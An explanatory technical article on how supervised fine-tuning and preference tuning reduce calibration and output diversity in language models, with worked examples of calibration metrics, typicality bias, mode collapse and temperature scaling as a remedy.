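# Cheap remedies for lost calibration and output diversity in preference-tuned language models

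## Preference tuning, calibration and output diversity

In preference tuning, developers train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. This training is a large part of why chat assistants answer questions helpfully and in a pleasant tone. It also has side effects, two of which researchers have studied steadily since 2023. The tuned model's confidence in its answers tends to exceed its accuracy, which is a loss of calibration. When a prompt has many acceptable answers, the model also tends to give the same few, which is a loss of output diversity. Researchers have proposed remedies that take little compute, from dividing the model's raw scores by a constant to asking for five answers instead of one. Whether these remedies remove the losses or only create problems elsewhere depends on what the training does and on how researchers measure the losses.

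### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a very large body of text but not trained further. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces the right name and then drifts into senators, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. A post-trained model built on the same base answers in two sentences and stops.

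Post-training covers everything that happens between those two models. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to predict the tokens of good responses to given prompts. SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining and differs only in its data. Because SFT rewards the model for reproducing particular responses, too much of it can narrow the output before any preference data are used. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), an overtrained checkpoint had a token entropy (a measure of spread, defined below) of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for a moderately trained one.

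Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which maps a prompt and a response to a single number. The standard recipe assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards mean an even split; a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is expected reward minus a penalty:

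E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y a response sampled from the model π under training, and π_ref a frozen reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that π itself produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when π puts a lot of probability where the reference puts little. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the tuned model gives one of them 90%. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37, and with β at 0.05 the penalty for the shift is roughly 0.018 points of reward. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to increase reward. In the objective's exact solution, each response has a probability proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially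 with its reward.

Lambert notes that the reference model is usually the SFT model. The penalty therefore does not tie the final model to the base model, and it does not protect any variety that SFT removed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. For each pair it takes the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r and minimises

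−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Each logarithm measures how far the model has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference. The loss falls as the chosen response's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's, which can happen without the chosen response becoming more likely. In practice, both probabilities often fall, and the rejected response's falls further.

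Post-training has grown considerably since OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern with about 10,000 instruction examples and a few tens of thousands of prompts for each later stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds, and some developers train separate specialist models and distil them into one. Comparing a base model with a released model therefore measures the effect of all of post-training, which makes it hard to tell how much of any loss in calibration or diversity comes from preference tuning.

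### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers commonly measure confidence by asking the model to write a probability or by reading it from the token probabilities. The second method is easy for multiple-choice questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) takes the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and divides each by their sum.

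The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. For example, a model gives 60 of 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 42 of them right, an accuracy of 0.7. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 20 right, an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Because the gaps are absolute, the ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It can also change with the choice of bins.

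More seriously, ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example is right 62 times out of 100. If it attached a confidence of 0.62 to every answer, all the answers would fall in one bin with no gap, and the ECE would be zero. Yet that confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Xiao and colleagues make the same point with a random guesser on four-option questions, which assigns 25% to every option and is right 25% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination.

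The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The results below compare three ways of reporting confidence for the same 100 answers.

| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first 60 answers, 0.6 for the other 40 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.254 |
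| 0.62 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| 0.7 for the first 60 answers, 0.5 for the other 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.226 |

A constant confidence of 0.62 gets a better Brier score than the original overconfident numbers, which is a fair indication of how much overconfidence worsens the score. The last row does better still because it corrects the level of confidence and keeps the ordering, as a remedy for lost calibration should.

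### The GPT-4 calibration plots

The best-known early evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but calibration on the same questions was markedly worse after post-training.

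Average accuracy hardly changed. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed much more (AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%). It was already known that calibration can decline without a fall in accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described networks whose calibration worsened while their classification error fell.

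If the model still picks the right option about as often as before, perhaps only the probabilities it assigns to the options need fixing, which could take little compute. But OpenAI measured accuracy on the exams and calibration on MMLU, so it did not show that accuracy held and calibration worsened on the same questions. It also withheld the details of the training method, so it is unclear how much of the change came from RLHF rather than the rest of post-training. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in open preference-tuned models, with ECE between 14% and 20%.

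OpenAI also reported a large improvement after RLHF in GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can separate true statements from popular falsehoods. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test. Going back to the base model would restore the calibration but lose this improvement.

### Measuring diversity

Responses can vary in wording (lexical diversity) and in meaning (semantic diversity), so diversity needs more than one measure. Counting distinct n-grams (runs of n words) across a set of responses gives an estimate of lexical diversity. This count alone can mislead, because two summaries can make the same point with almost no phrases in common. Embedding distance roughly measures semantic diversity. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.

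When the acceptable answers can be listed, diversity can be measured more exactly. Suppose a user asks a model many times to name a day of the week at random, and it says Wednesday 70% of the time, Thursday 20% and Monday 10%. Coverage is the share of acceptable answers that appear at least once in a given number of samples, here three out of seven. Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers, measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, about 1.16 bits here, and 2.81 bits when all seven days are equally likely. Total variation distance (TV) compares the model's distribution with a target distribution. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The model in this example has a TV of about 0.61 from a uniform target.

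Entropy can be measured over single tokens or whole responses, and the two measures may not rise or fall together. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates them and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

A model can lose variety among its answers to one prompt without losing variety across prompts, or the reverse, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, a model might write nearly the same poem every time a user asks for one about autumn. Another might vary its autumn poems freely but open every poem, on any subject, with the weather.

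### The first careful measurement of lost diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured per-input and across-input diversity. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small open base model, to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF with β at 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They calculated per-input diversity by scoring the diversity of each set of 16 summaries and averaging the scores over the posts. For across-input diversity, they scored a single pool containing one summary per post.

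For summaries of the same post, RLHF substantially lowered the n-gram and embedding diversity scores compared with SFT. The drop across posts was much smaller. A third metric, which counts how often sentences from different outputs contradict or entail one another, showed no meaningful difference within or across posts. The RLHF model's summaries were therefore more alike in wording and in embedding space, with no sign that they were more alike logically.

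Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the reward model selects one. Across inputs, the selected summaries were at least as diverse as those from plain SFT on the first two metrics. Selecting for high reward therefore cannot explain the whole drop in across-input diversity, and some of it must come from the way reinforcement learning optimises the reward.

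Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1.0 reduced per-input diversity, even though a higher penalty should hold the model closer to the more varied SFT model it started from. Higher penalties also generally produced worse summaries. This is evidence against using the KL penalty to increase diversity, though it comes from one model on one task.

The study compares RLHF only with SFT, so it leaves out any diversity that SFT had already removed from the base model. In initial tests on general instruction-following, the same metrics showed no meaningful difference between the two, which the researchers attributed to the metrics being designed for short outputs. RLHF models also write longer outputs, and most of the metrics are sensitive to length. The evidence that RLHF improves quality is also weaker than the headline result suggests. GPT-4, used as the judge, favoured RLHF over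 SFT on news articles, a kind of text absent from the tuning data. In a check on 25 articles, however, human labellers preferred each model's summaries to the reference 30% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 24% of the time for RLHF and 8% for SFT, though the sample is too small to settle much. RLHF's advantage on the hardest instruction-following set, which consists of prompts with several steps, also rests on GPT-4's judgement.

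Both results come from early 2023 models, GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B, and post-training has changed a great deal since then. The results show that the losses exist, but newer measurements are needed to determine how large the losses are in newer models and what it takes to reverse them.

### What counts as a cure

A remedy makes a loss negligible if it restores the property without materially reducing accuracy, helpfulness or safety, and without requiring materially more tokens, labelled data or access. Otherwise it replaces the loss with another drawback. Prompting for five answers uses tokens for all five, and fitting a correction to known answers requires someone to supply them. Many methods need token probabilities or model weights, which the company that runs a model may not release. Whether a drawback is material depends on the use. A few hundred extra tokens are negligible in a single conversation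 but matter a good deal in a pipeline that makes a million calls a day.

A remedy should be judged by whether it restores calibration or diversity, not just by whether it improves the metric. If a model answers 62% of questions correctly, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.62 brings the ECE to zero but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Similarly, a model that emits random words has very high entropy but hasn't recovered the range of answers it lost.

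## Why and where training concentrates probability

Preference tuning could narrow a model's output because raters favour predictable text, which skews the reward towards answers the base model already gives often. Even if the reward is accurate, the way the training objective trades reward against the KL penalty could narrow the output. Neither explanation covers SFT, but studies of open models with published checkpoints from every training stage have found that SFT often removes more diversity than any later stage.

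### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this preference typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology: people tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure how typical a response is, Zhang and colleagues use the log probability that the base model gives it. The reward then has one part for quality and another for typicality:

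r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π_base(y|x) + ε(x)

Here u is the true utility of response y to prompt x, α is the weight that raters put on typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Written as a formula, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses gives probabilities that add up to 1. Substituting the reward splits the exponential into three factors. The noise factor, exp(ε/β), is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the division. The typicality factor, exp((α/β) log π_base), equals π_base raised to the power α/β. If the reference model is the base model, this power combines with the π_ref already in front:

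π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ · exp(u(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any preference for typical text, α is positive and γ is above 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them widens the gaps between likely and unlikely responses. The effect is clearest among responses of equal utility, such as several equally good jokes, because only typicality then affects their relative probabilities. A weaker KL penalty strengthens the effect, since γ grows as β shrinks.

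The reference is usually the SFT model, in which case the solution is instead proportional to π_SFT · π_base^(α/β) · exp(u/β). The typicality term then sharpens a distribution that SFT has already changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the response with the higher base-model likelihood more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, with standard errors of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra typicality raised a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

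This is good evidence that raters favour likely text, but some of the effect may not be bias. Correctness is only one part of quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable under the base model and more useful. The regression would attribute that answer's advantage to typicality.

The estimates also need rescaling before they can be used in the formula for γ, because the regression used the average log probability per token and the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to 0.0057 on the whole-response scale. With β at 0.05, γ is then about 1.11, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 12.4. Even 1.11 matters for long responses. If one response has a log probability 20 higher than another's, the extra 0.11 in the exponent multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about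 ten.

The same tendency appears in four other preference datasets, where the preferred response was the more likely one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4, rather than human raters, labelled one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, and its rates were between 57.5% and 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues could not match these pairs on correctness, so some of the excess over 50% may reflect quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is some evidence against a feedback loop in which tuned models, acting as judges, reward ever more typical text.

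### Reversing the sharpening

Suppose a base model gives three equally useful responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the least typical response falls from one in five outputs to one in twenty.

The same arithmetic produces overconfidence. If these were answers to a factual question and the base model were well calibrated, the first answer would be right half the time, but the tuned model would give it a probability of 78%.

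Raising the tuned probabilities to the power 1/γ (here, taking cube roots) and rescaling gives back exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This works because the sharpening kept the responses in order and left each with some probability.

It works less well when the responses differ in utility, because the power also applies to the utility factor. Since βγ = α + β, the factor exp(u/β) becomes exp(u/(α + β)), so utility has less effect. Suppose, for the same three responses, that β is 0.05, α is 0.1, and response B has a utility 0.1 higher than the other two.

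| Distribution | A | B (best) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tuned on the biased reward | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Tuned, then raised to the power 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Tuned on an unbiased reward | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

Flattening brings response C back, but the best response now appears 45% of the time instead of 60%. Tuning on an unbiased reward would have produced it 76% of the time. Flattening therefore recovers variety but loses some of the quality gained from tuning.

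Temperature works on one token at a time, so it is not equivalent to applying this power to the probabilities of whole responses. A temperature of T divides the raw scores for the next token by T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales over the vocabulary. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power requires a single rescaling over all possible responses, which are far too numerous to list.

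The two operations can give different results. Suppose a response begins with token P or token Q with equal probability. After P there are two equally likely endings, and after Q there is only one. The three complete responses have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41. A temperature of 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each choice is either even or forced. The operations give the same result only when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test.

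### Collapse with an accurate reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the objective can specify a narrow output even if nobody has a bias towards typical text. They compared the probabilities of two responses in the exact solution, where the normalising sum cancels:

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

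If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, only the difference in reward matters, and a small β magnifies it. With a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the higher-scoring response becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. With a β of 0.05, it would be about 7.4 times as likely. Reward models are imprecise, so a difference of 0.1 between two poems may not reflect any difference in quality, yet at the smaller β the optimal model would write almost only the higher-scoring one.

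If two responses have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a maths problem has two valid solutions. The reference model writes one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and otherwise gets the problem wrong. Correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With a small β, training removes almost all the wrong solutions, and the valid ones end up at about 94% and 6%, so the common solution is still 15 times as likely as the rare one. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty also leaves this ratio unchanged.

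GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. This is a stricter standard than restoring the base model's diversity. In this example, training did not narrow the choice between valid solutions, and it made the rare one three times as common in absolute terms, but it did not correct the imbalance already present in the base model.

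Strengthening the penalty by raising β can either increase or reduce variety. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two groups of good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the lower-reward responses were nearly 7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula makes the two groups equally likely at a β of about 0.13. Below that value the higher-reward responses dominate. Raising β above it shifts probability further towards the lower-reward responses, which reduces variety. This could partly explain why Kirk and colleagues found less diversity with higher penalties, although a high enough β must return the reference model's own distribution.

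*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to the expected-reward term itself. The KL penalty only counteracts this effect, and developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called MARA, adjusts the rewards instead.

All these results describe the optimum. Training runs for a limited number of steps and may stop well short of it, so the formulas predict the direction of the change better than its size.

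### Why supervised fine-tuning narrows output

SFT involves no reward, but it can still concentrate probability because its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training responses, which may be narrow. If most of the example stories are set in similar villages, a model that fits them well will usually write about similar villages, even if its pretraining data included many other settings.

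Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that, across different training settings, models that fitted held-out fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories. To measure variety, they had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", used a judge model to label each story on eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name, and averaged the entropy of the labels. Adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further, so a developer who scales up a narrow dataset should expect less diversity.

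Training does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model either less or more diverse than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked diversity through the training of Olmo 3, an open model family. They tested 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, creative writing and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 outputs and calculated the average embedding distance between the final answers.

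All the checkpoints descend from one base model. The Think models, which learn to reason at length, go through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Instruct models answer directly and go through the same stages, but their SFT data come from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The results below show the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

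| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct model's 38% loss of diversity after SFT is a net figure. Its training began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and further SFT on the broader data reduced the loss to 38%. Fine-tuning on varied data can therefore restore some of the diversity that fine-tuning on narrow data removed.

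DPO then reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much diversity each model had left after SFT. If SFT has already narrowed a model severely, the chosen and rejected responses are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little difference between them to act on. How much diversity a training stage removes therefore depends on the stages before it.

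Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths mainly to training data and advise developers who value diversity to avoid copying from only one or two teacher models. The advice is plausible, but the lineages also differ in their starting points and in whether the model reasons before answering.

To check the last of these, they suppressed the Think models' reasoning. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their per-task results contain exceptions. On summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing the final Think model's reasoning raised diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, beating the reference summaries 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%. Suppressing reasoning is therefore hardly a remedy, but the loss of diversity depends slightly more on the answer format than the paper concludes.

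The sampling settings explain little of the loss in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, and the base model's diversity was only 11% lower at that temperature than at its recommended settings.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity at least partly because training changed them so little, which makes the figure a weak argument for skipping SFT and DPO altogether. Their quality also stayed close to the base model's. On the first attempt, they solved between 50% and 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model rated most RL-Zero versions' stories about level with the base model's.

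### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost diversity was variety among wrong answers, which users have no reason to want. Karouzos and colleagues measured the drop in diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all outputs and then among correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct outputs. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and under 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. The base model rarely solved HumanEval problems, so most of its variety there was among programs that didn't work.

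Restoring all of the base model's diversity on HumanEval would mainly restore its mistakes, but the narrowing among correct answers is still a problem. A common way to improve accuracy is voting, which means sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one, and it helps less when the answers are nearly identical. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49% right on the first attempt. Voting over 16 answers added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse.

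Open-ended tasks have no correct answers to filter by. On creative writing, Think and Instruct each kept 37% of the base model's diversity, while the judge model chose their stories over the base model's about 97% of the time. Both kept only 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value. Better quality justifies that loss less well, because some of the missing answers may express views that people hold. We can't tell from embedding distance which views, if any, disappeared.

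Much of this did not show up in word-level measures. On the creative writing task, the tuned Think model used a more varied vocabulary than the base model (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories were more similar to each other (embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

### Other training pipelines

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a stricter test. They asked models to sample from a distribution given in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the total variation distance (TV) between 200 draws and the target. For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, the mean TV over five targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO each raised TV by about the same amount, and reinforcement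 learning raised it by about a third as much as either.

Further training does not have to harm sampling. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained further from Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens without instructions, had a TV of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version reached 0.540. Jang and colleagues also scaled the weight change from OLMo-2's SFT. Removing this change returned the TV to 0.236, and increasing it by a quarter raised the TV from 0.317 to 0.410.

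*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text, on a story-writing task. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The stage with the larger effect can therefore differ even between two models from the same developer and family.

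Two other studies point to SFT. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that outputs were already very similar after SFT in the Olmo 3 pipeline and in Tülu 3. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how far a model's one-word answers were from those of a large field of models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance was 5.88 bits for the base model, 2.44 after SFT, 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning, and the model's own entropy fell in a similar pattern. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer the question at all, since a base model often continues the text instead. Within a set of candidate answers, the most common answer's share of the probability rose more modestly during SFT, from 0.44 to 0.58.

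*The Alignment Tax* (2026) concludes that DPO is the main cause, based on Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers with similar wording. The share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This is weak evidence, because the last two percentages represent only three and eight questions. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 during SFT and then to 8.01 during DPO, so by that measure the two stages contributed about equally.

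### Larger models can lose more

NoveltyBench, which introduced a benchmark that counts distinct valid answers, first reported that larger models keep less variety after tuning than smaller ones, even though they have learned about more kinds of text. Springer and colleagues confirmed this on their story task with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. The gap between base and instruction-tuned models widened with size because the base models' stories became more varied while the tuned models' stories became less varied.

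Asking a model to brainstorm first, or to write several stories in one context, only narrowed the gap. The second method also kept the tuned Llama models' diversity roughly constant as model size increased, instead of falling. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more diversity because they can fit narrow fine-tuning data more closely, which is consistent with their finding about fit and diversity.

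The pattern may not hold everywhere. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, the larger OLMo-2 model lost much less of its branching factor during SFT than the smaller one did. That study covers only two sizes, and the branching factor measures choices between tokens, not differences between stories. Still, the finding is a reason to test a large model before assuming it has lost more diversity than a small one.

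### How much of the loss comes from human feedback

Preference tuning's share of the loss varies widely among the pipelines with published checkpoints. In Olmo 3, DPO accounts for 4 of the 62 points that Think lost and 23 of the 66 that Instruct lost. In Jang and colleagues' test of OLMo-2, preference tuning accounts for 0.090 of the total increase of 0.206, a little under half. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the branching factor in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and found a still larger share.

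Human feedback is responsible for even less than these figures suggest, because preference tuning often uses no human ratings. Olmo 3's preference data came partly from Delta Learning, which pairs a model's answer with one from a weaker model, and partly from comparisons judged by GPT models. Zephyr's came from UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4. Human raters didn't choose the winning answers in these datasets, yet the output still narrowed. Human taste can still have an indirect influence, since the judge models were trained partly on human preferences.

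The best direct evidence that human feedback reduces diversity is Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study, but it has no base-model results, so we can't tell how much of the total loss comes from RLHF. A cleaner test would start from a single SFT checkpoint and tune one copy on human preferences, another on AI preferences, and a third on pairs matched for typicality. The comparison would also need to be repeated from a base model or a more varied SFT checkpoint, because DPO's effect depends heavily on how much diversity remains after SFT.

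Comparing only a base model with its released version makes it easy to attribute a change to the wrong training stage. In Jang and colleagues' comparisons of this kind across several model families, mean TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, which went through RLHF. It rose more, from 0.20 to 0.45, for Mistral 7B v0.3, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF.

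## Rescaling answer probabilities with a temperature

A developer may be able to correct an overconfident model's probabilities without changing its weights, whichever training stage caused the overconfidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this on models that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The tuned models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. Dividing the raw scores by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations.

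The derivation from typicality bias gives one reason to expect this result, since a temperature of γ exactly undoes that sharpening when the answer is a single token. But Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't repair. Post-training has become far more intensive since 2022, so the tests on newer models matter more than the original.

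### Fitting the temperature

Suppose a question has several options and the model gives option i a raw score z_i. With a temperature T, the probability of option i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

To choose T, the developer collects questions with known answers and finds the value that minimises the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. The log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A right answer with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.24 adds 1.4.

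If a model has a confidence of 0.95 in one of two options, its odds are 19 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, giving about 3.25 to 1, or a confidence of 0.76. The model still chooses the same answer. If it has a confidence of 0.95 on 100 questions and gets 76 of them right, the average log loss is 0.76 at a temperature of 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.55 at a temperature of about 2.55.

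Fitting T is easy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a standard search finds the best value. It also shows that the option probabilities are enough to fit T if the raw scores are unavailable. The main danger is fitting T on too few questions. If the model happens to answer all of them correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the rescaling makes the model more confident. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

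Dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy can't change. Mattei and Loureiro proved that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. More flexible versions, which give each option its own multiplier and offset, can change the model's answers and need more data to fit. The developer can also apply the temperature only when calculating the model's confidence, and generate text at the usual setting.

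### What a single temperature misses

Suppose a model answers history and law questions with a confidence of 0.95 throughout, but is better at history.

| | History | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Original confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence at T = 2.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Temperature that would match the accuracy | 1.34 | 6.01 |

With equal numbers of history and law questions, the overall accuracy is 0.76 and the ECE after scaling is zero. But the model is now underconfident by 14 points in history and overconfident by 14 points in law, so someone who uses it only for law would still trust it too much.

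A temperature also does little to improve discrimination. With two options, it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With four options, the order can change, but not necessarily for the better. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 on two options and almost nothing on the others, and a second has 0.60 on one option and the rest spread evenly. At a temperature of 2.5, confidence in the first answer falls to 0.52 and confidence in the second falls to 0.38, which reverses their order.

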